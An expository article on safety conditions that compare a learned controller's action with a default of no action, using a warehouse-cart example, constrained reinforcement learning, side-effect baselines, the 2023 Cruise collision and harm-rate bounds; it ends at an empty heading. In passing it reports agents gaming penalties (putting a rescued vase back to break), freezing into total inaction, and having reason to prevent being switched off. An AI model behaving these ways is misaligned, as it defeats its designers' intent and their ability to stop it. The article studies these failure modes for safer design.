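# Safety conditions that compare a learned action with taking no action

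## What the condition requires and when it is useful

A relative safety condition permits a learned controller to act only when acting is no riskier than taking no action. A learned controller is a program that learns its behaviour through training, usually by trial and error, so nobody can predict its decisions from a list of rules. What counts as taking no action depends on the application: a vehicle rolls on without input, a robot holds still, or a clinic continues its existing treatment. Engineers more often set a fixed limit on risk. The relative condition is most useful when taking no action is itself dangerous, because a fixed limit may then rule out every available action, including those that would help.

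Both kinds of rule use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and receiving rewards. The example is a delivery cart on a wet warehouse floor.

### States, actions and the chance of a violation

The cart's *state* is everything in the present that affects what happens next: its position, speed and heading, and the people and shelves nearby. In each state the cart can take one of three *actions*: coast, brake or swerve. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. As it moves, the cart receives a numerical *reward*, which is higher for faster deliveries, and training searches for the policy with the highest total reward. The states, actions and rewards, together with the probabilities of moving from one state to another, make up a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field.

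A cart trained only on delivery speed is not rewarded for avoiding people. The designer therefore adds a *safety constraint*, which requires the cart to stay at least 10 centimetres from every person and shelf. The constraint has to hold for a set time, called the *horizon*, which here is three seconds. The effect of any action is uncertain because exactly how slippery the floor is isn't known. The *violation probability* is the chance that the cart breaks the constraint within the horizon. This probability is p_a if the cart takes action a now, and p_0 if it takes the *default action*, which is coasting (zero input to motor, brakes and steering).

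In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods with formal guarantees, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) note that the field commonly treats "taking no action" as a member of the action set, most often a vector of zeros. Taking no action then has a violation probability like any other action, so a designer can compare it with the learned action.

The comparison also needs a convention for what the robot does after the first moment. The figures for the cart below are calculated as if it continues the chosen action for the full three seconds, and they would differ under another convention. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) score an action by the worst harm that follows if the robot then behaves as safely as it can. This gives a better score to an action that leaves the robot able to prevent harm later.

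### An absolute and a relative condition in two states

In state A the cart is sliding towards a row of shelves. In state B it is rolling down an open corridor, where a sudden manoeuvre is slightly more likely to cause a skid than to prevent harm. The probabilities are invented. The absolute condition is p_a ≤ 0.01. The basic relative condition is p_a ≤ p_0 − m, where m is the margin by which an action must be safer than the default. Here m is zero, so the condition is p_a ≤ p_0.

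| State | Action | Violation probability | Absolute: p_a ≤ 0.01 | Relative: p_a ≤ p_0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coast (default) | 0.20 | fails | passes trivially |
| A | Brake | 0.05 | fails | passes |
| A | Swerve | 0.12 | fails | passes |
| B | Coast (default) | 0.001 | passes | passes trivially |
| B | Brake | 0.002 | passes | fails |
| B | Swerve | 0.009 | passes | fails |

In state A, the absolute condition forbids braking, swerving and coasting, even though braking would cut the risk to a quarter of what it is under coasting. If the cart's software responds by sending no command, the cart coasts, which is the most dangerous of the three. The relative condition permits both braking and swerving.

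The reverse happens in State B, where every action passes the absolute condition but only coasting passes the relative one. Braking carries a risk of two in a thousand and fails the relative condition, although most warehouse managers would accept that risk if the cart had reached its delivery point and needed to stop.

Neither condition implies the other. Swerving in state A passes the relative condition and fails the absolute one, while swerving in state B does the reverse. The relative condition is only as demanding as the default is safe. If the default is unsafe, many actions pass. Swerving at 0.12 passes in state A even though braking at 0.05 was available, because the condition compares swerving with coasting, not with the safest action. If the default is very safe, almost no actions pass unless the designer allows some slack by setting a negative margin.

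Proposals for guardrails, components that screen an AI system's outputs or actions, include both types. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tests the absolute type, with a guardrail that rejects actions whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold C. A "cheating" version of the guardrail brought deaths in the simulated episodes close to zero when C was small enough, but the probability of death was high at C = 0.1. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also proposes blocking actions whose estimated risk crosses a threshold.

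*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer design with a relative condition. The guardrail estimates the probability of a harmful event twice, once if the system releases its prediction and once if it abstains. It withholds the prediction when release would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by a set amount or more. The authors point out that they need no separate assumption about how likely the harm is anyway. Their analysis does presume that withholding is the conservative option. Abstention carries its own risk in State A, and the authors say such settings require a separate analysis of the threshold.

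The absolute condition still has some merit. A system that freezes when it finds no sufficiently safe action can do useful work wherever freezing is harmless, and its owner can keep it away from emergencies. Part of the problem is that an owner whose cart keeps freezing will be tempted to raise the limit until it moves, and the higher limit then applies in state B as well.

### Constrained reinforcement learning

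Designers usually bring a safety limit into training through constrained reinforcement learning. Besides the reward, they define a cost, for instance 1 when the cart breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise, and look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the expected cost within a limit. In the notation of *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the task is to maximise E[R(τ)] subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ, where τ is one run of fixed length, R its total reward, C its total cost and κ the limit. If each run ends at the first violation, the expected cost is the probability of a violation during the run, so κ = 0.01 caps that probability at 1%, which is an absolute condition on the policy as a whole. Many algorithms enforce the limit with a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ on the cost. They train the policy on reward minus λ times cost, raising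 λ while the cost exceeds the limit and lowering it when the cost is below the limit, so the designer does not have to guess the right penalty.

The limit applies to an average over starting states, so a policy can meet it while acting badly in a rare state. Suppose that 4 per cent of the cart's runs start in state A and the rest in state B. A cart that coasts everywhere has an average violation probability of 0.04 × 0.20 + 0.96 × 0.001, or about 0.009. This is within the limit of 0.01, even though the cart chooses the worst action in state A, the only state where the choice matters. State-wise methods impose the limit in every state separately, which *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rightly describes as a more rigorous definition of safety. But the cart cannot satisfy a state-wise limit here, because no action meets the limit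 in state A.

### When no action meets the limit

After each round of training in state A, the algorithm adds a small step size times (p − 0.01) to the multiplier λ, where p is the current violation probability. Even if the cart has learned to brake every time, p is 0.05, so the addition is positive in every round. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives the general argument that where the expected cost exceeds the limit under every policy, the gradient for the multiplier is always above zero, so the multiplier goes to infinity. As it grows, the reward stops counting in those states, and *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the optimisation diverges unless the designer caps the multiplier. A cap works, but it is a hand-picked penalty in exactly the states where the automatic penalty failed.

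With a single multiplier for the whole policy, the problem in state A also affects state B. If half of the runs start in state A, even the safest possible policy (brake in A, coast in B) has an average violation probability of about 0.026, well over the limit. So the multiplier keeps increasing, and the cart eventually gives up deliveries in state B for reductions in risk that aren't required.

A system can enter such a state without having broken any rule. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes the safe set, the states that satisfy the constraint now, from the feasible set, the states from which the policy will continue to satisfy it. A cart one metre from a shelf and moving towards it at 3 metres per second is in the safe set, because the constraint requires only 10 centimetres of clearance. With a friction coefficient of 1.0,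 the cart needs about 0.46 metres to stop. With a coefficient of 0.3, plausible for a wet floor, it needs about 1.5 metres, so braking alone will not stop it in time.

In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) use the term *viability kernel* for the states from which the constraints can still be satisfied. Their definition requires that, for every way the uncertainty might turn out, some sequence of actions satisfies the constraints, but the sequence may differ from case to case. Suppose that braking in state A fails only on patches of floor where swerving would have succeeded. State A is then inside the kernel, but a cart that cannot tell the patches apart has no action with a violation probability below 0.05, so it cannot meet the limit of 0.01.

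Starting training only from states inside the kernel is not a sufficient remedy, according to Vaskov and colleagues, for two reasons. The policy may rarely or never visit parts of the kernel's boundary during training, and so may behave badly if it reaches them later. In some environments, outside forces or other people will also push the system out of the kernel wherever it starts. In their simulations of a rover driving on ground of uncertain friction, they deliberately started half the runs from states where the default policy (brake as hard as possible and steer toward the middle of the corridor) could not have prevented a violation.

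A second remedy is to change what counts as a violation. Krasowski and colleagues report that in practice designers often weaken the specification to "legal" or "passive" safety, which does not hold the system responsible for inevitable violations that others cause. This suits a car that another driver hits from behind, but it does not help the cart, because its problem comes from the floor and its own speed.

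Zhang and colleagues change the objective instead. Their controller maximises reward subject to the safety constraint when the constraint can be met, and otherwise minimises peak harm. They needed such a rule because many safety filters replace a proposed action with the nearest safe one, which is undefined when no safe action exists. In their simulations, a humanoid robot under a strong push learned to give up its balance and fall away from the region it had to protect. For the cart in state A, the corresponding rule would select braking if all collisions are equally severe. It is therefore stricter than the relative condition, which would also let the cart swerve. The robot relies on a learned estimate of future harm, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish from a formal certificate.

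*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) extends the problem to AI agents. It defines a safe set for an agent, outside which the agent will eventually enter a failure state whatever it does. A guardrail that first intervenes outside this set is too late to prevent the failure, though it may still make it less severe.

The relative condition avoids the infeasibility because its limit changes with the situation. In the simplest version that Vaskov and colleagues consider, the default policy's expected violation replaces the fixed limit. The default policy meets this limit, so some policy always does. With a positive margin, the default would fail its own test, so the rule has to be to take the action if it passes and the default otherwise. Vaskov and colleagues also warn that the simplest version does not produce safe policies, again because of averaging. If half of the cart's runs start in state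 A, coasting everywhere gives an average violation probability of about 0.10. A cart that brakes in A and swerves needlessly in B averages about 0.03, so it passes. At a minimum, the comparison has to be made in each state the cart visits.

### Names, and the decisions in order

The condition has no single accepted name. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) and *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) refer to harm relative to a baseline, which they define by the outcomes of particular cases rather than by two overall probabilities. Bengio and colleagues refer to excess log-odds over abstention. Related ideas appear in research on side effects, shields and stochastic control, usually without cross-reference. The conditions themselves also differ, so two systems described as "safe relative to a baseline" may have passed quite different tests.

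Anyone who wants to use such a condition therefore has to spell it out. The decisions come in roughly this order, since a change to an early one usually forces a fresh look at those below it:

1. **Constraint and horizon.** Which events count as violations, and over what period?
2. **Default.** What does the system do when the learned controller does not act, and how dangerous is that?
3. **Comparison.** Is it enough to compare p_a with p_0, or must the action do no worse than the default in the same circumstances?
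4. **Threshold.** How large is the margin or the slack, and does an absolute limit apply as well?
5. **Calculation.** Where do the probabilities come from? They may be learned estimates, or bounds from a barrier certificate, a function of the state that proves that the system stays out of danger or limits the chance that it does not.
6. **Enforcement.** Does the condition shape the policy during training, does a shield check each action during operation, or both?
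7. **Evidence.** What proof or experiment would show that the finished system meets the condition?

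## Choosing what counts as taking no action

With coasting as the default, the cart in state A may swerve. If the designer had chosen braking (0.05) as the default, the same swerve (0.12) would fail the safety condition. The floor and shelves are the same in both cases, and only what the cart does when its learned controller does not act has changed. In choosing a default, the designer also chooses how long the inaction lasts.

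### Kinds of default

The simplest default is zero control input. It takes no design work, but its effect depends on the machine. Zero input lets the cart coast if its motor and brakes take force commands, but makes it brake as hard as it can if they take speed commands. The same vector of zeros could therefore give values of p_0 that differ by a factor of four. In tasks that need continuous control, zero input may be close to the worst option. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a car on a highway, which will probably crash if its controller does nothing.

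A designer can instead add an explicit no-op ("no operation") to the action set, like the do-nothing action of agents that run simulated power grids. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. The designer then has to specify which other parts of the machine keep running, such as a wheel controller that holds the cart straight. Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein went further in a 2017 proposal, discussed by Lindner and colleagues, and imagined that nobody had ever switched the system on. The two versions can differ because even an idle machine affects its surroundings, as when a cart standing still blocks an aisle.

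Using a fail-safe manoeuvre as the default, such as braking, landing or pulling over, usually lowers p_0 and so makes the relative condition stricter. Vaskov and colleagues' rover had such a default. But a manoeuvre that is safe in most states may be harmful in the current one, and the system has to detect when it is.

The existing practice is the natural default when a learned system will replace something that already works tolerably (the clinic's current treatment, or the warehouse's old control program). Most owners want to know whether the new system is more dangerous than the old one, and this default makes that comparison directly. The designer can also estimate p_0 from records of how the old practice performed. But the condition then allows as much risk as the old practice did.

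A software agent's default is usually to refuse, either by declining the task or by releasing no output, as in the guardrail of Bengio and colleagues. Refusing mostly leaves things as they were if no work has begun, but it may not if the agent is halfway through a job. If an agent deletes the old copy of a customer database and then refuses to write the new one, the company is left with no database. Such an agent needs a different default for interrupted jobs, a fail-safe manoeuvre such as restoring the last backup.

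The next table applies three of these defaults to the cart, with a margin of zero. The figures for the old controller are invented, like the others.

| Default | p_0 in state A | Other actions that pass in A | p_0 in state B | Other actions that pass in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coasting (zero force) | 0.20 | Brake, swerve | 0.001 | None |
| Braking (fail-safe manoeuvre) | 0.05 | None | 0.002 | Coast |
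| Old controller (existing practice) | 0.10 | Brake | 0.0015 | Coast |

The default in the comparison also has to be what the system does after it rejects an action. Suppose the cart compares every action with coasting but brakes whenever an action fails the test. In state B, it rejects the swerve, at 0.009, and brakes, at 0.002, even though braking also fails the test.

Researchers disagree about what a default should represent. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) want it to represent what would happen anyway, even if that is bad, so that it filters out outcomes the agent did not cause. Lindner and colleagues want it to represent a safe policy, one that harms neither the environment nor the system. The first view suits a measure of responsibility, but the second suits a relative condition better because the machine will actually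 carry out the default, perhaps many times an hour. A safe default is also harder to provide. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that on a winding road a no-op leads to a crash at almost any moment, so an agent would face no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The violation probability p_0 is then close to 1, and nearly every action passes. They suggested "following the road" as a better default but conceded that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider how to design safe defaults for continuous control an open problem.

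### The Cruise collision of October 2023

In automated driving, the fail-safe manoeuvre aims to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition", which in practice is a stable stop. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) notes that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal, and that the industry document defining the term excludes safety from its scope. A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how much such a manoeuvre can differ from staying still.

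A human driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her and ran over her. Koopman's timeline, based on the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned, shows that the car had stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her. At 1.83 seconds it started moving again to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour and came to rest at 8.8 seconds. It might have continued for up to 100 feet if its software had not detected that a wheel was slipping. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator, also puts the dragging distance at about 20 feet.

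Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains why the car moved. After a collision, the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it stationary, depending on factors such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. The software classified this collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over. Cruise later updated the software and says the car would have remained stationary with the update.

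The car's default could be either pulling over or standing still, and the choice affects when the car may pull over. Suppose the constraint is that the car injures nobody in the next ten seconds. If pulling over is the default, it always passes because it is compared with itself, however dangerous it is. If standing still is the default, the car may pull over only when that is no riskier than standing still.

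Changing the default would not have been enough by itself. The car had lost track of the pedestrian, and a car with no record of a person underneath it will compute a low risk for pulling over, possibly lower than the risk of another vehicle hitting it while it is stopped in the lane. Koopman argues that after a probable collision with a pedestrian who then vanished from tracking, the car should have needed at least an override from the remote staff before it moved. Under this rule, standing still is the default, and the car needs better evidence before it moves. The rule is sensible on a city street at night, but not for a car stopped on a railway crossing.

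### How long the inaction lasts

Much of the work on this question comes from research on preventing side effects, where a learned agent disrupts its surroundings in ways that the reward does not cover. The usual method is to penalize the agent for deviating from a baseline state. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1}) at each step, where r is the task reward, s_{t+1} is the state the agent has reached, s′_{t+1} is the baseline state, d measures how far the first state deviates from the second, and β weights the penalty. A penalty on states differs from a limit on violation probability, but both need a baseline, and several of the mistakes in choosing one are common to both.

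The crudest baseline is the agent's starting state. It works if nothing else changes the world. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer who eats it, while the agent's task is to walk to a goal square. Once the customer has eaten, the world can never return to its starting state, which adds to the agent's penalty. The agent can avoid that part of the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Preventing events unrelated to its task in this way is called *interference*.

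The *inaction baseline* removes this incentive. It is the state the world would be in at time t if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen. But this baseline creates another problem when the belt carries a vase that will break at the far end and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so after the rescue the agent receives a penalty at every step because the real vase is intact. It does best to lift the vase off, collect the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

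The *stepwise inaction baseline* starts at each step from the state just before the last action and supposes that the agent did nothing instead. With this baseline, the agent incurs a penalty for lifting the vase only once, when it receives the reward. One step later the vase is off the belt in both the real world and the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back.

Starting afresh creates a different problem. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is intact immediately afterwards, as it would have been had the agent done nothing. When the vase breaks some steps later, the baseline already has it on the belt, so it breaks there too. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a starker case, in which an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase reaches the ground, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing after dropping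 it. A direct comparison of the two vases shows no difference at any step, although the agent broke one.

The standard fix is an *inaction rollout*. A simulator runs the default forward from two states, one where the agent has let go of the vase and one where it has held on. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent is penalized for letting go as soon as it does so. Krakovna and colleagues report that an earlier method, by Alexander Turner and others, compared the two rollouts at a single later time and missed whatever happened after it. Their version adds up the differences over all later steps. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that asking what happens if the agent does nothing from now on has another advantage. It requires only a prediction, while the inaction baseline requires a guess about a past that never occurred.

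A violation probability contains a rollout, because it counts violations over the whole horizon. Which violations it includes depends on the horizon's length. Ignoring air resistance, an object falls about 44 metres in three seconds, so a check with the cart's three-second horizon would detect the impact of a vase dropped from the tenth floor but miss that of one dropped from the thirtieth. A condition that starts afresh at each step also treats harm the controller has just set in motion as part of the situation. Once the vase is in mid-air, p_0 is close to 1 and every further action passes.

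### Relative reachability and the gridworld experiments

Besides a baseline, a side-effect penalty needs a measure of deviation. Krakovna and colleagues built theirs on reachability. Let N be the number of steps that a policy π takes to get from state x to state y. The reachability of y from x is

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N],

where γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. When γ_r equals 1, this is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching y. The obvious measure of deviation is then 1 − R(s_t; s′_t), the unreachability of the baseline state. It takes its maximum value of 1 after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead averages the loss of reachability over all states s in the set of states S:

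d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0).

A world with two vases, each intact or broken, has four states. Suppose γ_r = 1 and the agent can break vases but not mend them. All four states are reachable from the baseline, where both vases are intact. After the agent breaks the first vase, only two states are reachable, so the penalty is 2/4. After it breaks both, only one is reachable, so the penalty is 3/4. The unreachability measure gives a penalty of 1 in both cases. For the stepwise baseline, Krakovna and colleagues replace each reachability with its discounted average along the inaction rollout, (1 − γ) Σ_k γ^k R(s_{t+k}; s), where s_{t+k} is the state after k further steps of doing nothing. The same calculation applies to the rollout from the baseline state.

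They tested the combinations in 2018 on gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability.

| World | Desired behaviour | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Leave the dish on the belt | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Vase | Take the vase off and leave it off | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
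| Box | Push a box aside, not into a corner | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

In the box world, the unreachability measure failed with every baseline because both ways of moving the box are irreversible. An agent with no penalty scored 0 in the box world, 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, where 1 is the desired behaviour. The badly chosen baseline therefore caused the bad behaviour in the sushi and vase worlds.

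These results are now of historical interest. The agents had a perfect model of what a no-op would do, and the researchers chose the penalty weight β by its score on the true objective, which a designer would not have in practice. The exact measure compares all pairs of states, so it is impractical beyond small worlds like these. But the faults in the baselines don't depend on scale, because an agent with a far better model of the world would have the same reason to put the vase back.

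### When the agent should undo its own effects

The stepwise baseline removes every incentive to offset, including some that a designer would want to keep. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout models it doing nothing afterwards. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it. With the inaction baseline, in which the agent never opened the door, closing it avoids the penalty. For this reason, they recommended in 2020 that designers apply the default from the start of the episode, although they had favoured the stepwise version two years earlier.

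That again produces an agent that returns the vase to the belt. They propose fixing this by rewarding a state instead of an event, so that the agent receives the reward in every state where the vase is intact and would lose it by putting the vase back. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of the states it is maintaining. Many tasks have no state that marks completion. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

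Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would be free to undo its effects except those that follow causally from reaching the goal. The vase would stay intact because that follows from the goal, but the agent could close the door, which it opened only as a means. This requires a causal graph of the environment, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a distinct goal state. Naiff and Goel propose a compromise that needs less knowledge. The agent chooses a plan for a limited window and compares it with doing nothing for the same window. It then has a reason to close the door behind it, but no reason to reverse changes from long ago that other people may now rely on. The comparison still misses effects that occur after the window.

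A relative condition sets a limit and doesn't reward returning to the baseline, so it gives the agent no reason to put the vase back. But it also never requires the agent to close the door. Once the door is open, leaving it open is the default, which satisfies the condition when the margin is zero because it is being compared with itself. A designer who wants the system to clean up after itself can apply the condition to whole plans, so that opening the door, going out and closing it count as one action.

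### What the system does after the compared action

So far the cart has continued its chosen action for the full three seconds, but the calculation can instead switch to a policy after the first step. Lindner and colleagues consider it logical to continue the baseline with the default, but find the choice less clear for the action. If the default follows the action, the rollout cannot represent any manoeuvre that takes several steps, such as jumping and then preparing to land. They recommend developing other continuations, such as the agent's current policy.

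The difference can decide whether an action passes. Suppose the cart's default in state A is braking, with p_0 at 0.05, and the best manoeuvre is to swerve for half a second and then straighten up. If the learned policy continues after the swerve, the violation probability may be 0.03, so the swerve passes. If the default takes over and the cart brakes mid-turn, it may skid, and the probability may be 0.15, so the swerve fails.

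Continuing with the default is more restrictive, but it makes the whole run no more dangerous than following the default from the beginning, provided that the probabilities are correct. Suppose the run ends at a fixed time. Let p_a be the chance of a violation before then if the system takes action a now and follows the default afterward, and let p_0 be the chance if it follows the default from now on. After the system takes a, the average of the new p_0 over the possible next states, counting 1 wherever a violation has already happened, is p_a. The system takes a only if p_a ≤ p_0, so the average p_0 never rises from one step to the next. At the end of the run, this average equals the probability that a violation has occurred, so that probability is at most the initial p_0.

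The argument fails for a horizon that moves forward with the system, such as the cart's three seconds. An action whose harm arrives after 3.1 seconds passes now, and by the next check the harm may already be part of p_0. The argument also fails, as it stands, if the learned policy supplies the continuation. That estimate goes out of date whenever training changes the policy, and it is valid only if no later check blocks the steps it relies on. For example, a check may allow the cart to swerve because the policy would then straighten it, but if the next check rejects the straightening, the cart brakes in mid-turn. *FAITH* assumes that the robot afterwards behaves as safely as it can, which has a similar weakness where the robot cannot find or carry out the safest behaviour.

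### The incentive to remain inactive

A comparison with inaction can also rule out every action an agent could take. Lindner and colleagues trace this to environments in which small disturbances grow. An agent that moves about changes the air currents and eventually the weather, so the world soon differs in countless details from the one in which it stood still. A penalty on these differences is then large for every action. If the penalty has a large weight, the agent does nothing, but if the weight is small, the agent can cause real damage, because the penalty doesn't distinguish damage from harmless change. Lowering the weight step by step until the agent starts to move doesn't reliably solve this, because a single step can take the agent from total inaction to unsafe behaviour. Better predictions make the problem worse, since the agent can then foresee more of the differences.

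Following Armstrong and Levinstein, they propose to fix this by comparing probabilities instead of individual trajectories. The weather would have varied without the agent too, and averaging over such outside disturbances removes most of the spurious difference. When they wrote in 2021, nobody had turned this into a working penalty. A relative condition of the form p_a ≤ p_0 has the same advantage, and it also concerns only a stated event, such as the cart coming within 10 centimetres of a person. It does not solve the problem of state B, where the default is so safe that hardly any other action passes.

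Averaging has a drawback, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10 per cent of the time. They want the agent to leave the person alone when the person knocks over the vase, and to avoid breaking it itself in the other 90 per cent of cases. An average doesn't separate these cases, so they would compare acting with not acting under the same random events. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulation.

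### Failing to help and doing harm

Doing nothing can also be wrong, and whether it counts as harm depends on the default. Philosophers call this the *omission problem*. For example, Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs, which would have made him happier, but decides not to. If harming someone means leaving them worse off than if one had acted differently, Alice has harmed Bob. But most people would say that she has only failed to benefit him.

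The definition gives the expected answer of zero harm if the default is that Alice keeps the clubs, because she then does what she would have done by default. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands the clubs over, and keeping them harms him. Alice keeps the clubs in both versions, but her obligation changes the default. Similarly, a passer-by who leaves a patient untreated does no harm relative to a default of no treatment, while a doctor whose guidelines require treatment does harm by leaving the patient untreated, because the default is then to treat.

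Choosing a controller's default therefore involves deciding what the controller is responsible for. If the cart's default is coasting, a cart that coasts into the shelves in state A has met the relative condition. If the warehouse has made the cart responsible for stopping, the default should be braking, and coasting fails the condition because its risk is 0.20, compared with 0.05 for braking.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a related penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*. They built gridworlds in which an agent earns its reward for reaching a goal quickly and can free a person from a large vat only by smashing it. In one layout the vat stood on the shortest route, and an agent with no other motive smashed it and freed the person in 98.7 per cent of episodes late in training. When the researchers added a penalty for side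 effects, the figure fell to 0.3 per cent. Across the four layouts with a trapped person, agents with the penalty freed the person in at most 0.3 per cent of episodes. When the researchers added a separate reward term for the other person's situation, the rate was at least 99.5 per cent in every layout.

A relative condition with a margin of zero also permits a rescue without requiring one, because the default always passes. To get the system to help, the designer has to put the rescue into the reward or choose a default under which the system already helps.

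## Comparing the outcomes of acting and not acting

Even after the designer has fixed the default, the claim that braking is safer than coasting can mean two things. The first is that braking leads to violations of the constraint less often, averaged over everything the designer does not know about the floor. This is the comparison p_a ≤ p_0. The second is that braking hardly ever causes a violation that coasting would have avoided. This is a claim about the harm rate, the probability that the action leads to a worse outcome than the default would have in the same circumstances. Trying each action many times will reveal p_a and p_0, but two actions with the same violation probability can have very different harm rates.

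### From two probabilities to a range of harm rates

Suppose that in a third state, C, braking and coasting each have a violation probability of 0.10. Occasions when the cart is in state C fall into four groups, according to what would happen under each action. The letters stand for the share of occasions in each group.

| | Coasting would be safe | Coasting would violate |
|---|---|---|
| **Braking would be safe** | Safe either way (s) | Rescued by braking (b) |
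| **Braking would violate** | Harmed by braking (h) | Lost either way (d) |

The second row adds up to p_a = h + d, and the second column to p_0 = b + d. Subtracting one from the other gives p_a − p_0 = h − b. Since b cannot be negative, the harm rate h is at least p_a − p_0. It also cannot exceed p_a, the total of its row, or 1 − p_0, the total of its column. Therefore

max(0, p_a − p_0) ≤ h ≤ min(p_a, 1 − p_0).

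In state C the harm rate can be anything from 0 to 0.10. If it is 0, the same 100 occasions in every 1,000 end in a violation whatever the cart does. If it is 0.10, braking causes 100 violations and prevents 100 others. Both cases are consistent with the two probabilities, so narrowing the range requires more information.

| State | Action | p_a | p_0 (coasting) | Possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
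| A | Brake | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 to 0.05 |
| A | Swerve | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0 to 0.12 |
| B | Brake | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| C | Brake | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 to 0.10 |

Because p_a − p_0 equals h − b, the relative condition with a margin of zero requires only that an action prevent at least as many violations as it causes. A positive margin requires the action to prevent more violations than it causes, but sets no fixed limit on how many it may cause. The absolute condition does set a limit, because h can never exceed p_a. For example, an action with p_a ≤ 0.01 causes a violation in at most one case in a hundred.

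Conversely, a harm rate h of zero implies p_a ≤ p_0. If h is only known to be at most 0.01, p_a can exceed p_0 by up to 0.01, which gives the weaker relative condition p_a ≤ p_0 + 0.01.

### What a randomised trial leaves open

Even if the warehouse ran a perfect trial in state C a million times, with a coin toss deciding whether the cart brakes or coasts, the owner would not learn which of the four groups any run belonged to. The owner would know p_a and p_0 almost exactly, but each run would show what happened under only one action.

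Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, studied this problem for medical treatments, social programmes and websites. His example is an A/B test, in which a website shows each user one of two versions at random. If half the users click under each version, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half the users click and stopped the other half from clicking. He proves that even unlimited data can determine the share of people harmed only in degenerate cases, where for nearly every kind of person the outcome under at least one of the two options is certain.

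Extra information about each case can narrow the range. Kallus applies the bounds separately to each group of people with the same recorded characteristics, then averages them. He proves that this gives the narrowest range the data allow. For the cart, suppose a sensor shows whether the floor is dry or wet, and each occurs half the time in state C.

| Floor | p_a (brake) | p_0 (coast) | Possible harm rate |
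|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0 to 0.02 |
| Wet | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 to 0.18 |
| Average | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.10 |

The averages are the same as before, but the owner now knows that braking every time causes harm in at least 8 per cent of cases. With the sensor, the cart can avoid most of that harm by braking on dry floor and coasting on wet. This policy has a violation probability of 0.02 and a harm rate relative to coasting of at most 0.01. Much of the apparent gap between the average and the individual case therefore comes from information the controller lacks. Comparing p_a with p_0 in each state, where the state includes all the information the sensors can supply, removes that part of the gap.

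Kallus applied the method to a French experiment with unemployed people, who received standard benefits, counselling from a public agency or counselling from a private firm. The outcome was whether they found work within six months. Moving everyone from private to public counselling would have had a slightly positive average effect. Without the participants' characteristics, the data were consistent with this change harming nobody. Including the characteristics raised the lower bound on the share of people harmed above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people would have been worse off. The characteristics predicted outcomes poorly, and the range of possible shares stayed wide. Kallus notes that the method cannot identify the people harmed, for the same reason it cannot count them.

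### Structural causal models

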